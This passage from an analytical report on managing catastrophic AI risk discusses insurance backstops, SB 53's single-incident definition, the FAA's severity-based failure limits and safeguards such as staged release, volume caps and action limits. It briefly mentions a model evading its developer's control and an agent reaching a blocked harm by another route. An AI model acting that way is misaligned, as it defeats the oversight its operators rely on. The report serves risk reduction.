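The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and claims that cyber losses, unlike AI losses, do not spread to everyone who runs the same software. But CSIS also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update disrupted many companies at once. Cyber insurers therefore already cover a risk that partly resembles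 AI risk, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's argument.

CSIS also argues that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee has a cost even in years when nobody uses it. If the $100 billion event had a 0.5% chance each year, the government's share would average about $400 million a year. Unless insurers or AI companies paid a fee of that size, taxpayers would be subsidising them.

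Free protection could also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest losses. Once the industry's $20 billion is used up, neither insurers nor model providers would save any money under the scheme by limiting an event's losses to $30 billion instead of $100 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a related criticism, that the American terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness.

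Deciding when the government should pay would be harder than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies that have no regulator in common. Vague wording can lead to years of litigation. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses, until they settled in 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. It also advises collecting loss data first, because Congress would need the data to set sensible amounts.

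Private alternatives include catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and a mutual insurer owned by the model developers. The bonds would need an equally clear definition of the disaster. A mutual would give developers a reason to check one another's safety, but it would have few members to share a loss. If three members split a $30 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion.

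## Setting limits for high-stakes deployment

Insurance pays only after a loss, and policyholders still bear much of the risk from a shared fault. Operators and regulators can also limit the risk before a system goes into use. The limit can apply to a single output, to the expected loss over a year or to the worst single event, and a system that meets one of these limits may fail another.

### Per output, per year or per event

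In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, the catastrophe is a large, irreversible money transfer. Human review alone cannot bring its probability below about 0.066% per session. That rate is within their illustrative limit of 0.1%, and an operator who watched 100 sessions would have a 94% chance of seeing no such transfer. But over a million sessions a year, it would produce about 660 catastrophes, and the limit would allow 1,000.

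The limit on risk per session has to become stricter as volume grows. For the chance of any catastrophe in a million independent sessions to be at most 1%, the probability per session can be at most about one in 100 million. At that same rate, the chance of any catastrophe in ten million sessions is nearly 10%.

A limit per session also ignores dependence between sessions. The 660 transfers could happen one at a time throughout the year or all come from one attack in a single afternoon, and the probability per session would be the same. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend separate limits for single sessions and for the whole fleet.

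A limit on yearly expected loss accounts for volume, but it treats many small losses the same as one very large loss with the same total. A limit on the worst losses can distinguish them if it uses a suitable measure. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 on financial loss in the worst 1% of sessions. As they added review and better ways to reverse errors, value at risk fell below $2,500, but expected shortfall never did. The remaining catastrophes occurred in fewer than one session in 100, so value at risk did not include them.

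An operator could set the maximum error rate per output by working back from the losses it must avoid over the whole deployment, rather than choosing one that looks small. Yearly expected loss is a reasonable basis for damage that can be repaired or compensated. For deaths, or for losses that would bankrupt it, the operator also needs a separate limit on single events.

### Legal definitions and developers' thresholds

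California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the single event. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

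- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The next table applies the $1 billion figure to three invented deployments, assuming that all the damage is to property and involves conduct on the list. It also applies an expected-loss limit of $50 million a year.

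| Losses | Expected loss a year | Within the $50 million limit? | Could one incident exceed $1 billion? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 200,000 separate losses of $100 each year | $20 million | Yes | No |
| A 1% chance each year of one $2 billion loss | $20 million | Yes | Yes |
| 50 million separate losses of $100 each year | $5 billion | No | No |

Only one of the two deployments with an expected loss of $20 million meets the legal definition. The deployment that causes $5 billion of damage every year does not meet it, because no single incident is large enough.

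Much depends on what counts as one incident, a term that SB 53's list of definitions does not include. If one flaw lets a model steal $1,000 from each of two million accounts over a month, the total is $2 billion, but a court might count this as one incident or two million. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft had the broader wording "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Insurers have the same difficulty deciding which claims belong to one event.

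The list of conduct also excludes many ordinary errors. An update that led to 60 deaths through mistaken drug doses would probably not qualify, even if all the deaths happened in one hospital on one day. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of a model, but it does not forbid the release of a model that poses such a risk.

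Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do rather than the losses it could cause. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to an expected-loss limit but has no number. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold, though the company still tests for these abilities. None of the wording Anterola and colleagues quote covers many attacks exploiting the same weakness at once.

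Bank regulation has dealt with shared weaknesses more directly. In SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, US regulators asked banks to consider their models in aggregate, including models that rely on the same data or assumptions. Srivastava reports that new guidance replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI.

SB 53 may eventually produce some evidence on shared faults. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Each report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers need not report a shared cause or the number of deployments affected, so readers may not be able to tell from the summaries that several incidents had the same source.

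### Aviation's rule for severe failures

Aircraft regulators set a limit for each level of severity. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the American aviation regulator on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, gives these approximate upper limits:

| Severity of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---:|
| Minor, such as slight extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
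| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, meaning two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If p and L are positively linked, the worst errors may also be the most common, and this rule forbids that combination. A manufacturer cannot offset a high rate of hazardous failures with a very low rate of minor ones.

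The limit for catastrophic failures also accounts for volume. The FAA aims for such a failure never to occur during the service life of all aircraft of a type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a given catastrophic failure has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time.

The same number would be far too lenient for an AI system that produces a million outputs a day. At one catastrophe per billion outputs, the system would cause an average of 3.65 catastrophes over ten years. To match the aircraft's 9%, the rate would have to be about one in 40 billion. An AI regulator who borrowed from aviation would therefore have to copy the reasoning about the whole fleet instead of the figure.

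A system also has to meet its limit when the risk is highest, not just on average. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA expects the manufacturer to meet the limit in those phases instead of averaging the risk over a typical flight. In the earlier example with ordinary and bad days, the system's error rate averaged 0.145% but was 1% on bad days. By the FAA's reasoning, the bad-day rate would have to meet the limit.

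The FAA also requires an analysis of common causes of failure. No single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability, unless any experienced engineer would agree that it could not happen. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as one failure. Manufacturers must consider shared power supplies, sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. If the same rule applied to AI, two copies of one model would not count as two safeguards, and two different models would count only if the operator could show that they fail independently. That would be difficult, given the evidence that different models share mistakes.

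Aviation's methods transfer only partly to AI models. No practical test could confirm an error rate of one in a billion, as Butler and Finelli argued for software. The FAA accepts strict control of the development process as part of the evidence for complex aircraft systems, which nobody can test exhaustively. Operators of AI models have less insight into how the system works, and unlike metal fatigue, attackers search for its weak points. The separate rule for common causes is easier to adopt because it requires tracing what the safeguards share rather than measuring a tiny probability.

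### Measures that weaken each link

Once an operator has set its limits, it can choose safeguards according to the kind of dependence that threatens them.

| Measure | Link it weakens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | One update makes all outputs wrong together | The fault does not appear in the trial |
| Volume cap tied to review capacity | High volume lets more errors escape review | Reviewers miss errors at any volume |
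| Automatic stop | A fault causes more errors the longer it lasts | Damage happens before the stop |
| Different models for different uses | One fault affects every use | The models share data or mistakes |
| Limit on each action | Wrong outputs also become more costly | Many small losses add up |
| Removal of a permission | An attack raises both the number and cost of errors | The system finds another route to the same harm |

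Staged release means giving an update to a small share of users first. Suppose a fault would cause 10,000 errors in a day of full use, after which the operator would repair it. A one-day trial on 1% of traffic causes 100 errors and has an 80% chance of detecting the fault. In the other 20% of cases, the operator releases the update to everyone and the fault causes 10,000 more errors. The expected number of errors is 100 + 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,100, which is 79% lower than without the trial.

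The size of the trial affects both terms. If every error in the trial has the same independent chance of alerting the operator, an 80% chance of detection from 100 errors implies about 1.6% per error. The results for other sizes are:

| Share of traffic in the trial | Errors during the trial | Chance of detection | Expected errors in total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No trial | 0 | none | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15% | 8,500 |
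| 1% | 100 | 80% | 2,100 |
| 3% | 300 | 99% | 380 |
| 10% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

A trial on about 3% of traffic is best here, but only assuming that more errors always make detection more likely. If 20% of faults never appear in a trial of any size, the 3% trial leads to 300 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,300 errors, slightly more than the 1% trial.

Staged release is likely to miss several kinds of fault. Attackers may wait until everyone has the update, since a trial gives them few targets. A trial of 10,000 outputs will almost certainly miss a fault that only one request in a million triggers. A trial in a calm week does not show how a trading system behaves in a market crash, and a trial on 1% of traffic does not show whether the full volume would overload reviewers. Some harm, such as that from wrong tax advice, takes longer than a day to appear. Staged release lowers the expected loss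 more reliably than the worst loss, because the faults it misses still reach every user.

A volume cap prevents overload directly. In the earlier review example, reviewers could check 10,000 outputs a day, and adding another 10,000 caused 100 more errors to escape. If each escaped error costs $1,000, the extra outputs each cost $10 in expected damage, while the average over all 20,000 is only $5.50. An operator who earns $8 per output might look at the average and keep expanding, even though each output above the cap loses an expected $2.

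Automatic stops limit how long a fault can last. If the trading firm Knight Capital lost its $440 million at a constant rate over 45 minutes, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. Srivastava and Sah combine such a stop with human approval of unusual orders in one of their alternative scenarios for the firm. A stop also carries risks because it interrupts the service for every user at once, so the operator of a system that hospitals rely on needs a fallback that can handle the full load.

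Limits on single actions control severity. Srivastava gives the example of a company server that rejects any refund above a set amount, whatever the model has written. The limit has to work outside the model, since an attacker who controls the model could otherwise remove it. He also recommends bounding the size, rate, scope and duration of a failure together. Suppose each refund can be at most $100, each of 1,000 agents can issue at most 50 an hour, and the operator can stop them all within four hours. The largest possible loss is then $100 × 50 × 1,000 × 4, or $20 million. The operator can calculate this without knowing how failures are correlated, because it is the loss if every agent issues the maximum refunds until stopped. A cap of $500,000 an hour on the whole fleet would reduce the largest possible loss to $2 million.

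Using different models for different uses can keep one model's fault from affecting every use, although models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee prove that even agents with different models and unrelated faults can fail together if they copy one another more closely under stress. For example, trading agents might follow one another's sales during a crash. Using different models would not prevent this unless the operator also limited how the agents influence one another.

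### Whether only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a possible loss is both irreversible and large enough to break the limit, no amount of review or repair can replace prevention. In their worst scenario, an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. These sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so they alone put the expected shortfall at nearly $30,000, compared with a limit of $2,500. The simulated shortfall is about $148,000, because most of the transfers are much larger than $50,000.

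The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible transfer, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. But in the simulation Nagaraj and Lee ran before introducing the theorem, review blocks each harmful action it examines with probability 0.9, including irreversible transfers. They acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of these transfers, the theorem's minimum loss must be multiplied by 1 − q, and prevention is then "partially substitutable". They call the result a claim about how a system is built, "not a universal law".

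By their own figures, review that blocked 90% of the transfers, whatever their size, would cut the expected shortfall from $148,000 to about $14,800, still nearly six times the $2,500 limit. Review would have to block about 98.3% to meet that limit, even if no other losses counted towards it. Blocking 90% could be enough for a company with a limit of $20,000. So prevention is not always necessary, but the alternative may require better review than an operator can provide, especially during an attack that overloads the reviewers.

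Prevention in the model is also incomplete. The cheapest solution makes about 99% of irreversible transfers impossible, although Nagaraj and Lee set prevention's cost at four times review's. If the remaining 1% occurred at the worst-case rate, there would be about 50 to 60 irreversible transfers in a million sessions. Review that blocked 98.3% would leave about 100. The two safeguards differ in degree, and both could meet the per-session limit while allowing dozens of catastrophes a year.

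What happens when reviewers are overloaded matters more than whether a safeguard counts as review or prevention. If a transfer goes through unless a person objects, an overloaded reviewer lets it happen. If the agent can't make transfers and a person must authorise each one separately, overload only causes delay. Nagaraj and Lee class the second arrangement as prevention, although it still depends on human judgement. It protects against missed reviews, but a tired reviewer could still approve every request.

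Removing a permission completely also helps against attackers. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a detector has to keep up with attackers' abilities, whereas no attacker can use an action that the system cannot perform. This holds only if the operator has found every route to the action. An agent that cannot send money but can change a supplier's bank details may still cause the same loss.

### What the limits cost

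Every safeguard reduces the benefit of automation. Srivastava and Sah look for the level of automation that minimizes the sum of automation cost, oversight cost and expected loss per decision. In their lending example, human review is worthwhile if it costs less than the $1,050 per application that it saves. A lender that could identify the riskiest loans might get most of this saving by reviewing only those.

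Delaying an update may harm people other than the operator. If a new version of a medical system would prevent 50 injuries a day, a one-day trial on 1% of patients allows about 49 injuries that releasing it to everyone at once would have prevented. A fair comparison has to count these injuries as well as the harm from a possible fault.

Staged release can also slow repairs. If a fault is already causing 10,000 errors a day, testing the repair on 1% of traffic for a day allows another 9,900 errors. In the earlier example the trial prevented 7,900 errors, so delaying this repair would do more harm than good even if the repair were certain to contain a new fault of the same size. A trial would make sense only if the repair could do much more damage than the original fault. Operators can avoid most of this problem by keeping the previous version ready and returning to it without a trial.

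Using several models reduces the damage that one fault can do, but it means more systems to test, monitor and update. If an operator divides the 3,000 independent tests of the earlier example among four models, each model gets only 750. Even if all four pass every test, the operator can only bound each one's error rate at about 0.4%, compared with about 0.1% for a single model that passes all 3,000.

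Companies may still choose too little prevention, because they pay its full cost while some of the benefit goes to others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of companies whose systems can infect one another, each company invests less in prevention than would be best for the group, and the gap grows with the damage its failure can do to the others.
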